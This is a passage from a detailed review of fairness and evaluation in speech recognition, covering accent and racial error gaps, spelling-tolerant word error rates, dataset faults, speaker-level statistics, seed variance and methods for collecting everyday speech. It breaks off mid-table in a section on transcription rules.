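Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, checked the captions for 80 people, eight men and eight women from each of five regions. All had posted "accent tag" videos, in which people say where they are from and read out words whose pronunciation varies, such as "caramel" and "lawyer". Captions were worst for Scottish speakers, with a word error rate of 52% for women and 55% for men, compared with 38% for Californian women and 30% for Californian men. The rates would probably be much lower for connected speech, because single words give the software no context.

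New Zealand speakers had lower error rates than Scottish speakers, although New Zealand has fewer people and similar income per head. This counts against one explanation Tatman considered, that Scotland is too small or too poor a market to get good captions. A follow-up study, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017), found reliable differences by dialect and race in YouTube's captions, but not in Microsoft's Bing Speech.

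In 2020, a team led by Allison Koenecke tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to Digital Watch's *Speech recognition systems present racial disparities, study finds*. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers, but in fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. The gap was wider for people who used more African American English. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) describes a similar result in US home health care, where four other recognisers all did significantly worse for Black patients.

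Systems also differ in which accents they recognise poorly. In another set of results that Jimenez and Kern list, Google's recogniser had a WER of 19% for women from Belfast, while Amazon's had 56%. Amazon's error rates were lowest for Londoners who spoke West Indian English, so a minority accent doesn't always have the highest error rate.

### Sixteen systems over four years

Metzger and colleagues asked whether larger models will eventually close such gaps. They tested 16 systems, including several versions of Whisper, released between October 2021 (Mozilla's DeepSpeech) and November 2025 (Meta's Omnilingual). They divided the four collections into eight datasets. None of the systems' developers had used these collections to evaluate their models, so none had tuned a system to do well on them.

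The gap in each dataset was the highest average word error rate (WER) for any accent minus the WER for the standard accent, which was southern British English in one dataset and mainstream American English in the others. The average gap was smallest between Irish and southern British speakers, at 9 points, and largest between Vietnamese-accented and American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*, at 26 points.

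To look for a trend, they correlated each system's release date with its gap. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. Only the British and Irish dataset (−0.75) and L2-ARCTIC (−0.60), in which people with six different first languages read English sentences, showed a significant decline. In L2-ARCTIC, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the British and Irish dataset, the gap shrank for most of the period but widened with each of the latest releases, and Omnilingual's gap was back at the four-year average.

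In the other six datasets, the gap rose and fell with no clear trend. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be significant, so a slow decline could have gone unnoticed. The evidence that large gaps have persisted is therefore better than the evidence that they aren't shrinking at all.

Progress was uneven partly because newer systems were often worse than older ones, especially on the worst-served accent. The table gives the average increase in WER, in percentage points, for only the pairs of systems in which the newer one had a higher WER.

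| Dataset | Worst-served accent | Increase, worst-served accent | Increase, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-ARCTIC, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| British and Irish accents | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, human rights declaration | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
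| ALLSSTAR, hearing test 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing test 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference between the two accents is significant in every dataset except the Speech Accent Archive and the British and Irish dataset. Part of the difference arises because doubling everyone's errors adds more percentage points to a high error rate than to a low one.

Still, some of the drops are too large to explain that way. Speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, read short English sentences from a hearing test. Their WER was 45 points higher on one list of sentences and 65 points higher on the other with Meta's MMS than with Whisper large-v2, which was released five months earlier. When an Nkore speaker read "draw me a sheep", Whisper large-v2 transcribed it correctly in 2022, but NVIDIA's Canary wrote "turn me a say" in 2025.

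Metzger and colleagues think that such drops reach released systems because developers seldom test for them. In their own reports on these systems, developers describe 61 evaluations on English datasets but considered accent diversity in only 12. Four of the ten model families had no such evaluation, including MMS and Omnilingual, two of the main starting points for low-resource languages. Every developer tests on standard American English, so a system that got much worse at it would probably never be released.

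Some large datasets contain many accents, but an overall score can hide poor performance on them. VoxPopuli, for example, has 29 hours of accented English out of 1,800 transcribed hours. A model could fail on all 29 hours without much effect on its average score.

### The worst accent and unlike systems

This study focuses on the worst-served accent, which makes the gaps look larger or less stable than other choices might have. Metzger and colleagues point out that this focus is common in fairness research, since an average over accents can improve while one group is left with an unusable system. But the highest of 22 error rates is likely to be high partly by chance. ALLSSTAR has 102 second-language speakers with 21 first languages, or about five per language, so one or two unclear readers could determine which accent has the highest error rate.

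Some of the comparison groups are also weak. The Irish recordings are all of men, while half of the southern British ones are of women. Some recent systems show a gap of about 20 points on unscripted speech, but this figure is uncertain because the only unscripted dataset has just 22 samples and its one standard speaker is a member of the research team. The other seven datasets contain read speech.

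The analysis also treats 16 very different systems as one series. Meta built MMS, for example, to cover more than a thousand languages, and hardly anyone dictating in English would have switched to it from Whisper. Metzger and colleagues reply that developers compete on the same error rates, and say they wanted to describe the field as a whole.

This comparison is reasonable evidence that a buyer can't assume a newer system handles accents better. It is a poor test of whether the best technology is improving, which would require comparing the leading system at each date or successive versions of the same product. The series ends in November 2025, so it doesn't cover anything released in 2026.

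### Live voice models

*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) tested two newer systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. These models listen and reply in speech, so the audit measured how often they correctly answered a comprehension question about a spoken text.

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
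| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The share of wrong answers nearly doubles, from 6.2% to 11.9% for OpenAI's model, though this gap of about five points is small next to Metzger and colleagues' figures. The two studies measure different things. A model can mishear several words and still answer correctly.

Shamsaie and Modarressi used Google's text-to-speech software to read 120 texts aloud in 24 synthetic voices, six for each accent, with different ages and genders. Every voice read the same texts in the same styles, which is almost impossible to arrange with real people. But the result shows how the models handle one program's imitation of a Mandarin accent, which may differ from how people from Beijing speak English.

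Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the gap can't be only a quirk of Google's software, because OpenAI's model shows it too. That rules out a special match between Google's voices and Google's model, but an unnatural voice could cause errors in both companies' models. The researchers also found that ten openly available models ranked similarly on synthetic and real speech, but they did not repeat the question-answering test with real speakers.

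Their quality check may have made the gap look smaller than it is. They ran the clips through a speech recogniser and regenerated the 3.1% in which it got more than 5% of the words wrong. If the accented voices failed this check more often, it removed some of the accented speech that is hardest to recognise from the test, much as an automatic filter can remove it from a training set.

### Pronunciation and grammar in African American English

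Strict scoring of small differences in sound could explain some of the accent gap. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* tested this by counting similar sounds as correct. The gaps between accents and between ethnic groups shrank, but largely the same groups still scored worse.

Grammar is another possible cause. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compares one feature of pronunciation with one of grammar in 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 people. The pronunciation feature is dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test". The grammatical feature is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". The grammar of African American English allows this only in the present tense, and only where standard English would allow a contraction such as "she's".

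Leaving out the verb went with a much higher WER in all five systems:

| System | Overall WER | Increase without "is" or "are" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 11.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours of training data | 55.3% | 13.6 |
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training data | 56.4% | 9.7 |

Dropping a consonant raised WER by at most 3.2 points, and in four of the five systems this effect disappeared when the analysis counted each stretch of speech only once. The dropped consonant mainly affected the transcription of its own word, which every system was less likely to get exactly right. When a dropped consonant and a missing verb occurred together, their effects roughly added up. The larger wav2vec 2.0 model and the Kaldi model with more data made fewer errors overall, but the increase in their WER from a missing verb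 was no smaller.

Part of this penalty comes from how WER is calculated. If someone says "she happy" and the system writes "she is happy", the WER is 50%, although the meaning is intact. But the errors seem to go beyond an added "is", since the systems were also less likely to get certain other words right, such as "test" or "hand", in sentences without the verb.

The recordings may also explain some of the difference. They date from 1966 to 2019, and the proportion of sentences with and without the verb varies between sets of interviews. Mojarad and Tang acknowledge that they did not adjust for this. They also tested only the smallest Whisper model and no system built on a large language model.

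The results also don't show that grammar matters more than pronunciation in general. Koenecke's team found an equally large racial gap when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so that gap could only come from differences in how they sounded, and dropped consonants are just one of those differences.

The study does give a reason to be careful with rules against "ungrammatical" speech. A reviewer who rejects "she happy" as a mistake removes a regular sentence pattern from the training data, and a transcriber who adds the missing "is" teaches the model to write words that nobody said. The Bambara project avoids both problems with its rule of leaving grammar uncorrected.

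Common Voice's rules are less suitable because they are lenient about unfamiliar pronunciations but strict about missing words. In this study, dropped consonants had little effect on WER, while missing verbs had a large effect. A project that collects read speech could instead keep clips with missing words and correct their transcripts, or include sentences in the local grammar among its prompts.

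How much this would help is unknown, because Mojarad and Tang tested existing models and did not compare models trained with and without such sentences. Transcribers may also find it harder to tell a mistake from another region's grammar in a language that few people write, especially if they have studied the language for only a few years.

### What repeated failure costs speakers

Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked 215 speakers of under-represented varieties of American English what they do when a speech system misunderstands them, which error rates don't measure. The participants included African American, Native American, Creole and Caribbean speakers in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson.

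Most of them (82.8%) repeat themselves. At the three sites where the questionnaire listed specific changes, about 73% speak louder, 71% slow down and 60% choose different words. More than a quarter of all participants imitate the voice assistant, and about a fifth ask someone else to operate the device. One person on the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" for Siri.

Many participants blamed themselves, even when they knew the software was at fault. One in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found that recognition errors made African American users feel "othered".

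About half of the participants (49.8%) chose "I just stop using it", and in Tucson, where most participants were Native American, 80% did. Liang and Wassink interpret this as abandoning the technology, but the question asked how people deal with a problem, so some may have meant that they give up on the task at hand. All the participants said they used voice technology regularly, so it is unlikely that half of them had stopped using it permanently.

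The survey also had no comparison group. People with standard accents repeat themselves to voice assistants too, so the survey can't show how much more often its participants do so, or how much of this effort is due to dialect. Participants were volunteers, and Liang and Wassink did not measure how accurately any system transcribed their speech. The answers are still good evidence of what participants do and feel.

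Three-quarters of the participants (75.5%) would give voice samples to improve the software, although some wanted to be paid. Projects that lack such speakers may therefore be limited more by recruitment than by people's willingness to take part.

These habits also affect the data that services collect. People who give up leave no recordings, and those who stay may speak more slowly, more loudly and in a more standard way than they do at home. A helpline that uses its own calls to measure the accent gap will probably find a smaller gap than its callers would face if they all spoke naturally.

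## How far can the error rates and audits be trusted?

Where spelling isn't standardized, the published word error rate (WER) is often too high because the scorer counts valid transcripts as wrong. Many comparisons between groups of speakers also include too few people to be reliable.

### Valid spellings counted as errors

WER compares spellings rather than words. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) gives the example of "Gadigal", a name some people write as "Cadigal". If a recogniser writes one spelling and the reference has the other, the mismatch counts as a full word error.

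In some languages, such cases are common. For *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), evaluators looked at frequent words that a model had never transcribed correctly. They judged that the errors were not real for all 19 Dholuo words and all 20 Hausa words, but for only 2 of the 20 Chichewa words. The evaluators checked only the words with the worst scores, so their results can't be used to correct the overall WER.

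In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked transcribers to correct a model's output in 22 languages, then compared the corrected text with the original human transcripts of the same recordings. The average word error rate between the two versions was 20.4%. Much of the difference was in spelling, but some came from mistakes and unclear audio, and the transcribers may have left some of the model's errors uncorrected.

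The team then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose alternative spellings for each word, had native speakers correct the lists, and counted any listed spelling as right. This lowered the average error rate of the team's own model by 6.3 points and narrowed its lead over Gemini from 18.1 points to 11.5. In Tamil, the lead fell from 17.4 points to 4.3. Gemini was slightly behind Sarvam's Saarika in Tamil by ordinary WER (44.4% against 44.1%), but ahead once the scorer accepted alternative spellings (21.5% against 23.5%).

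Spelling variation affected WER by about 14 points in Malayalam and Tamil, but only about 5 in Gujarati and Marathi, so ordinary WER is a poor way to compare languages. *Voice of India* already used the measure that tolerates spelling variation, so spelling probably explains little of the large gap it reports between Malayalam and Hindi.

### How Vimarsha stores several valid transcripts

Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, built a 100-hour test set for the same 22 languages. It stores the accepted transcripts of each clip as a lattice, a sequence of positions with one or more valid forms at each. The team built it in four steps:

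1. Several speech recognisers transcribe the clip.
2. Software lines up two of the transcripts, then adds the others one at a time. Where they agree, the position has one form. Where they differ, it keeps all the versions.
3. A native speaker removes wrong forms and adds missing ones, using web searches as evidence of usage, and a second person checks the result.
4. The scorer compares a system's output with the path through the lattice that gives the fewest errors.

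Here is an invented English example:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted forms | the | colour / color | catalogue / catalog | costs | twenty / 20 | rupees |
| Output | the | color | catalog | cost | 20 | rupees |

The output has four errors in six words, a WER of 67%, when scored against a single reference with the first form at each position. The WER falls to 17% when the output is scored against the lattice, because only "cost" is then wrong.

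The earlier project used a language model to suggest spellings, which risks including forms that nobody writes. Vimarsha's suggestions come from speech recognisers, so they are spellings that systems produce. But the lattice may be more complete for the recognisers that supplied the first draft, if annotators miss valid spellings that only other systems produce.

Vimarsha has 43 hours of fairly clean field recordings from 5,099 speakers and 56 hours of clips from online videos. All ten systems had higher error rates on the videos. The rates rose from roughly 10–15% to 27–34% for the best two, IndicConformer and Saaras, from 12.2% to 36.8% for Amazon's recogniser, and from 35.8% to 89.0% for GPT-4o Transcribe. The team chose clips on which three recognisers disagreed or that contained noise, laughter or other difficult sounds, and some clips contain choirs and yodelling. The figures therefore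 don't estimate accuracy on typical online speech.

IndicConformer came first on both parts of Vimarsha, though the order of the systems below it differed. But in *Voice of India*, Bhogale and colleagues found that Sarvam Audio had the lowest error rate in 13 of 15 languages. Two tests can therefore have different winners even when their scoring is similar and their teams overlap. Vimarsha's field recordings follow the protocol of an earlier dataset from the laboratory that built IndicConformer, which may favour that model. The other authors work at Sarvam, so the makers of the three leading systems also made the test, a conflict of interest like the one in AfriSwitch.

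The gaps in error rate between demographic groups depend on the system. IndicConformer's error rate varied by less than two points across age, gender and area, while Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of more than five points between graduates and people with no schooling. The kind of speech mattered more than any of these traits. Gemini's error rate was 22% on read speech and nearly 39% on conversation.

Nobody has published Vimarsha's results scored against a single transcript, so the lattice's effect on the rankings or the demographic gaps is unknown. The lattice could change the gaps if, for example, younger people use more English words with several accepted spellings.

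Even when every valid spelling is accepted, WER counts all words equally, and in Bambara human judges preferred a model with a higher WER. Error rates can also be much lower for units smaller than a word. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) report a Yoruba WER of 78.8%, a CER of 30.5% and an error rate of 15.1% for features of individual sounds. The last figure suggests that many wrong words are nearly right, but a reader would still have to correct most of them.

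### Faults in the standard test sets

No scoring method can correct a test set that contains the wrong language. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked three of the most widely used collections, Common Voice, FLEURS and VoxPopuli. They measured properties such as clip length and the share of each recording that contained speech, and asked native speakers of about 40 languages to review 100 random sentences from each language's data.

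The first type of fault, micro-level, comes from weak quality control, and software can often detect it. In Common Voice, half of the clips in 35 languages last less than four seconds, and Zulu, Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole each have only one recorded speaker. The FLEURS sentences come from Wikipedia and are mostly formal, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well a system handles conversation.

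Macro-level faults come from misunderstanding how a community speaks and writes. FLEURS labels some recordings as Egyptian Arabic, but 98.6% of their sentences are in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. Part of the steep rise in Egyptian Arabic errors from FLEURS to the YouTube tests therefore probably comes from the change in variety rather than from noise or informality. The Cantonese data in FLEURS contains no sentences in written Cantonese, and the Fula data covers only the dialect spoken in Senegal.

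In Norwegian, WER can depend heavily on which written standard the reference transcripts use. Lau and colleagues tested a model trained on Bokmål, the more common of the two official standards. Its WER was 23.8% on FLEURS, which is mostly Bokmål, and 49.1% on Common Voice, which is mostly Nynorsk, the other standard. Deletions and insertions hardly changed, but substitutions rose from 10% to 35%, and most of these were Bokmål spellings of words that the reference had in Nynorsk.

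Lau and colleagues found that macro-level faults are more common in less institutionalised languages, meaning those with less support from schools, governments and agreed written standards. They found no such faults in VoxPopuli, which covers European parliamentary languages. The link is plausible, but they don't give a correlation coefficient in the main text. Official support can also produce two competing standards, as it did for Norwegian.

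Their most extreme case is Taiwanese Southern Min in Common Voice. Most of its prompts are single words or short phrases, each written twice, once in Chinese characters and once in Latin letters. Speakers evidently read each prompt aloud only once, so a recogniser that transcribed every word correctly in one script would still be marked down for leaving out the other. Less than half of the 21 hours of audio is speech.

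The contributors sensibly included both scripts so that more people could take part. Most speakers are not confident reading or writing the language, and those who are confident differ in which script they prefer. It would have been better to store the two versions as alternatives, as Vimarsha does. Lau and colleagues recommend settling the script, dialect and level of formality with the community before recording starts.

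### Why a thousand clips may be only five voices

Most audits also report a margin of error, often calculated with the bootstrap. Software draws clips at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many clips as the test set contains, and then calculates the WER. It does this perhaps a thousand times, and the range covering the middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error.

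This assumes that each clip is a separate piece of evidence. But two clips from the same person share a voice, an accent and often a microphone and a room. If the recogniser struggles with one, it will probably struggle with the other. A standard approximation for the number of independent clips that a test set is worth is

effective clips = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of clips, m is the number per speaker, and ρ is the correlation between the error rates of two clips from the same speaker.

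The remedy is to draw speakers instead of clips and include all the clips from each speaker drawn. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, tested this on simulated comparisons of two recognisers. With 30 related clips in each block and a correlation of 0.2, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true difference only 54% of the time. Drawing whole blocks raised this to 95%. On real meeting recordings, drawing whole blocks made the interval about twice as wide.

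Marivate and colleagues' Swivuriso dataset includes a Tshivenda development-test split with 1,655 clips from five speakers, none of whom appear in the training data. Each speaker contributes an average of 331 clips. If ρ, the correlation between clips from the same speaker, is 0.1, the 1,655 clips provide about as much information as 49 independent clips.

Five people are too few for an audit by age. The dataset has five age bands, and one person per band would show only how well the system recognises that person's speech. An audit by gender would be hardly better. Suppose three of the speakers are women and two are men. Even if gender made no difference, there would be a one-in-five chance that the two men were either the two best-recognised speakers or the two worst. Resampling by speaker wouldn't solve this problem, because there are only 126 different combinations to draw.

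The split is also weak for comparing two recognisers. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), a study of impaired speech, uses an exact test that has only 32 possible outcomes with five speakers. Even if one recogniser beat the other on all five, the two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Someone auditing a system that had not been trained on Swivuriso could instead use all 98 Tshivenda speakers in the public release, though few of them are old.

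Many audits still calculate confidence intervals by resampling clips. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* does this for Fair-speech, so its intervals may be too narrow. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) acknowledges that, with few speakers, such intervals mainly describe uncertainty about which clips were sampled.

### Comparing like with like

In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate each speaker's error rate first and then average over speakers, so that talkative people don't count for more. This can change a conclusion. In the study of impaired speech, one result was significant when every character counted equally but not when every speaker did.

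They also give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

δ is the gap to be detected, and σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The two z values are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 20% risk of missing a gap. If σ is 15 percentage points, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group. (Herron and colleagues describe a one-sided test, which would need only about 28, but their figure of 35 fits a two-sided one.) Detecting a five-point gap takes about 141 speakers per group, which is more than the Tshivenda dataset has in total. Recording more clips per person makes each speaker's error rate more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between speakers.

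To isolate the effect of voices, an audit also needs similar noise levels and equally difficult sentences in each group. But if one group lives in noisier places, removing the noise would hide a problem that its members face.

Other traits can create a false gap. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 20% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers, whatever their gender. If 80% of the men in the test are Black but only 20% of the women are, the average WER will be 18% for men and 12% for women. The audit will show a six-point gender gap that is entirely due to the different racial mix of the two groups.

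Something like this seems to have happened with Fair-speech, the English dataset in which some systems made about twice as many errors on men as on women. The men in the dataset are far more likely than the women to be African American. Herron and colleagues tested three speech recognisers on it and first compared groups without adjusting for other differences between them. Error rates were much higher for men than for women, higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group, and no lower than average for native English speakers. The age result was suspicious because voices change little in middle age.

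They then compared only groups that matched on every other recorded trait. The overall differences by age and gender disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates. This also helped explain the odd result for native speakers, because the higher error rates were among Black native speakers.

Herron and colleagues conclude that they can reasonably rule out broad effects of gender and age. That is a little strong, because matching divides 593 people into many small groups, and results varied a lot between them, so the analysis could have missed a modest gap. It is also unclear how they averaged by speaker, since another team working with Fair-speech says the dataset has no speaker identifiers.

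They recommend removing speakers with extreme error rates, who may have an unusual voice or a faulty recording. But an audit is supposed to find people the system fails, so it would be safer to report the results with and without these speakers.

### Training the same model again

These checks all concern the test, but the model also depends on chance. Training uses a random seed, a number that determines such things as the order of the recordings, so training again with a different seed gives a slightly different model.

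In *Seeds Before Objectives*, Batra, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained recognisers for Garhwali, a language of the Indian Himalaya, on 8.8 hours of speech, using five random seeds for each method. The standard method had an average word error rate of 47.0%, and a method that gave more weight to difficult clips averaged 47.8%. But the best run of the second method reached 46.8%, so anyone who compared that run with a typical run of the standard method would have reported an improvement.

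Gaps between speaker groups can vary much more. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned an English recogniser on 460 hours of audiobooks with six different seeds. The six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 4.7 points for Black speakers in Fair-speech. The usual interval from resampling the clips of a single run was only 1.8 points wide.

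The team also varied how strongly the model compresses the audio. In a balanced set of nine runs, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8%. For the gender and age gaps, compression explained about 90%.

Ginjala and colleagues measure the gap as the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall rate. If those rates are 12%, 4% and 8%, the gap is 1.0. They estimate that when two systems are trained once each, a difference of up to 0.30 between their gaps could come from the random seed alone. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech lowered this threshold only to 0.28, although the seed mattered less on most other measures. The estimates are rough because they come from six runs of one kind of English model. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in a low-resource language.

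The random seed matters less for judging a released product, because all its users get the same model and its failures affect them whatever the cause. The seed matters a great deal for claims that a method or a mix of speakers narrows a gap. For example, differences of a point or two in the experiment with eleven gender mixes could easily come from the seed. The 20-point rise in errors for Ulster speakers when the Irish training data left them out is much harder to explain that way.

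### Fair by which measure?

Suppose an auditor has measured everything correctly and must choose between three recognisers. In this invented example, 90% of callers speak the main dialect, 10% speak a regional one, and everyone talks the same amount.

| | WER, main dialect | WER, regional dialect | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 40% | 13.0% | 30 points |
| System B | 20% | 25% | 20.5% | 5 points |
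| System C | 30% | 30% | 30.0% | 0 points |

A has the lowest average error rate, B has the lowest error rate for the worst-served group, and C has the same error rate for both groups. C is the easiest to reject because B has lower error rates for both groups. The choice between A and B depends on how much extra error for the majority is acceptable to give regional speakers a service they can use, and no formula can settle that. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* also concludes that no single measure captures fairness, because some definitions of it conflict.

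Real systems can behave like C. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested five models on Dutch children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers. A small Whisper model that they had not fine-tuned had the worst average WER, at 49.0%, against 39.3% for the best model. Yet it had the lowest bias on five of the eight measures in their comparison. (They write that it was lowest on all of them, which their own figures contradict.)

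On speech to a machine, Whisper's average error rate for these groups was only 1.6 percentage points above its rate for standard adult speakers in conversation. For the best model, the gap was 21.5 points. Whisper looked fair because its error rate for the standard speakers was also high, at 54%.

Patel and colleagues recommend publishing error rates for each group and kind of speech, along with the median, the spread and a relative measure of bias. They also suggest asking users about their experience. For low-resource languages, the error rates for each group are the most useful part, as long as the audit also reports how many speakers each rate is based on.

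## How can a dataset take in everyday speech?

An audit can measure accuracy on everyday speech only if someone has recorded and transcribed some. Projects have four main ways to collect speech in people's own words: showing them pictures, asking them open questions, recording conversations and using radio archives. All four produce hesitations and unplanned sentences, but they differ more in who speaks, what the speakers have agreed to, and whether anyone gets interrupted.

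### Pictures, questions, conversations and radio

For WAXAL, the Google-led collection of African speech, Diack and colleagues had people describe pictures covering at least 50 topics from local life. Participants don't have to read, and the same pictures work in any language. They spoke for at least 15 seconds in their usual surroundings. Reviewers rejected 5.1% of the segments for heavy noise, cut-off speech or descriptions that didn't match the picture.

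But describing pictures produces a narrow kind of talk. In one Akan transcript, the speaker says roughly that there are many people here, some are wearing smocks, some are dancing, and some are standing and watching. The speaker never asks a question, makes a request or says "I", all of which a caller to a helpline would probably do.

These picture descriptions differ enough from read speech to affect speech recognition. A test in six languages compared the released version of Meta's MMS, which had trained on the read sentences of FLEURS, with a version fine-tuned on WAXAL. The fine-tuned version's word error rate (WER) was about seven points lower on WAXAL recordings but about six points higher on FLEURS. Training on either kind of speech therefore seems to prepare a model about equally poorly for the other.

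Open questions bring out more opinions and memories. In Common Voice's scripted project, a contributor might read "I'm going to the beach this weekend". In its Spontaneous Speech project, the Mozilla Foundation explains, the contributor would answer a question about their weekend plans. The project is meant to capture slang, pauses and code-switching, which people seldom produce when reading. However, the recordings lack the replies and interruptions of a conversation.

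Recording conversations captures how people reply to each other. The BABEL project recorded telephone conversations in 17 low-resource languages, and Monsoon paired strangers by phone. Recruitment is harder because two people have to be free at the same time. Each speaker can be recorded on a separate track, though, which lets a transcriber follow both voices when they overlap. Strangers who are assigned a topic are still unlikely to talk like people who know each other well, such as a couple arguing about money.

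Radio archives are a source of existing speech. For *Using Radio Archives for Low-Resource Speech Recognition*, Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech (2021) collected 142 hours of audio from six Guinean stations, leaving in phone calls, music and noise. They pretrained a model on this audio without transcripts and compared it with one that Facebook had pretrained on 960 hours of English audiobooks. They then used each model to recognise 105 commands, digits and names in French and three Guinean languages. Accuracy was similar (88.0% with the radio model, 88.8% with the English one), although the radio model was pretrained on about a seventh as much audio. On 84 clips, the radio model was better at telling the three Guinean languages apart (79% correct against 65%).

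That is good evidence that messy radio is useful for pretraining, but the recognition test didn't measure transcription of everyday speech, because its 49 volunteers spoke fixed words and phrases. Kunkado went further by transcribing Malian broadcasts.

### Who speaks, and what they agreed to

| Method | Control over who speaks | Consent | Speech it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | High: the project recruits speakers and records age and gender | Each speaker agrees | Questions, requests, personal stories, interruptions |
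| Answering questions | High in an organised project, low on an open website | Each speaker agrees | Replies and interruptions |
| Recorded conversation | High: the project recruits and pairs speakers | Both speakers agree, but not the people they talk about | Private talk between people who know each other well |
| Radio archive | Low: the station chose the speakers | The station agrees; presenters and callers may not know | Private talk, and people who never go on air |

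Consent is weakest for radio. The Guinean and Malian stations let the researchers publish their recordings, but neither paper mentions asking the people on air. Someone who phones a programme that lasts an hour hasn't thereby agreed to be in a permanent dataset for training software. One of Kunkado's published examples contains what seems to be a phone number, perhaps the station's own. A project could ask stations to announce on air that the recordings will be published and give listeners a way to object, and it could remove phone numbers and private names before release.

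Individual consent doesn't remove every privacy risk. WAXAL's partners obtained informed consent and removed personal details, but Diack and colleagues note that a voice can still suggest someone's background. The Common Voice data for Wixárika, a language of Mexico, has only ten speakers. Users of the data must agree not to identify them, but neighbours could probably recognise their voices.

### Do people speak carefully when someone is recording them?

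Researchers want to know how people talk when nobody is observing them, but can find out only by observing them. The linguist William Labov called this the observer's paradox. None of the four kinds of project seems to have measured how being observed affects speech, for example by comparing the first minutes of a session with the last.

A few transcripts show that speakers are aware of being recorded. In the English Spontaneous Speech data, one person explaining how elections work remarks, "I have now spoken for thirty-five seconds", and another finishes with "I talk too much already". Both answers are full of hesitations and repeated words, so this awareness evidently doesn't make everyone speak tidily. It may have more effect on the choice of language, since a person who thinks a Bambara dataset should contain only Bambara may avoid French without being told to.

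Conversation probably weakens the effect of being recorded for a dataset, because people have to attend to each other. People on the radio weren't speaking for a dataset, but presenters are professionals speaking to an audience. A project that wants relaxed speech could record friends or relatives, tell them that mixing languages is fine, and leave out the first few minutes of each recording.

### Transcription rules that keep the speech usable

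Transcribers can still remove everyday speech that the microphone captured. In the curated Bambara dataset, for example, a tag replaces French words. In Kunkado, Diarra and colleagues had transcribers write French words in French spelling, between double underscores. This keeps the words and marks them as French, so users can count the switches between languages or remove mixed sentences. The transcribers wrote Arabic expressions, mostly religious formulas, in Latin letters without a fixed spelling, because a standard would have required specialist knowledge.

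Noise and overlapping speech need their own tags. The curated dataset uses one tag for both inaudible speech and overlapping speakers, so users cannot search for overlaps alone. It uses another tag for sounds ranging from applause to children. Kunkado has separate tags for overlap, inaudible speech, laughter, coughing and music, among others.

Numbers written as digits are quick to type and easy to check, but they don't show which language the speaker used. Kunkado uses underscores to show this, so its rule for digits depends on its rule for foreign words.

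Before training, the Kunkado team used software to simplify these detailed transcripts. In this fragment, a speaker is quoting a saying when somebody talks over them (*voilà* is "there you go", *donc* is "so", and the tag in capitals is French for "overlap"):

| Version | Transcript |
|---|---|
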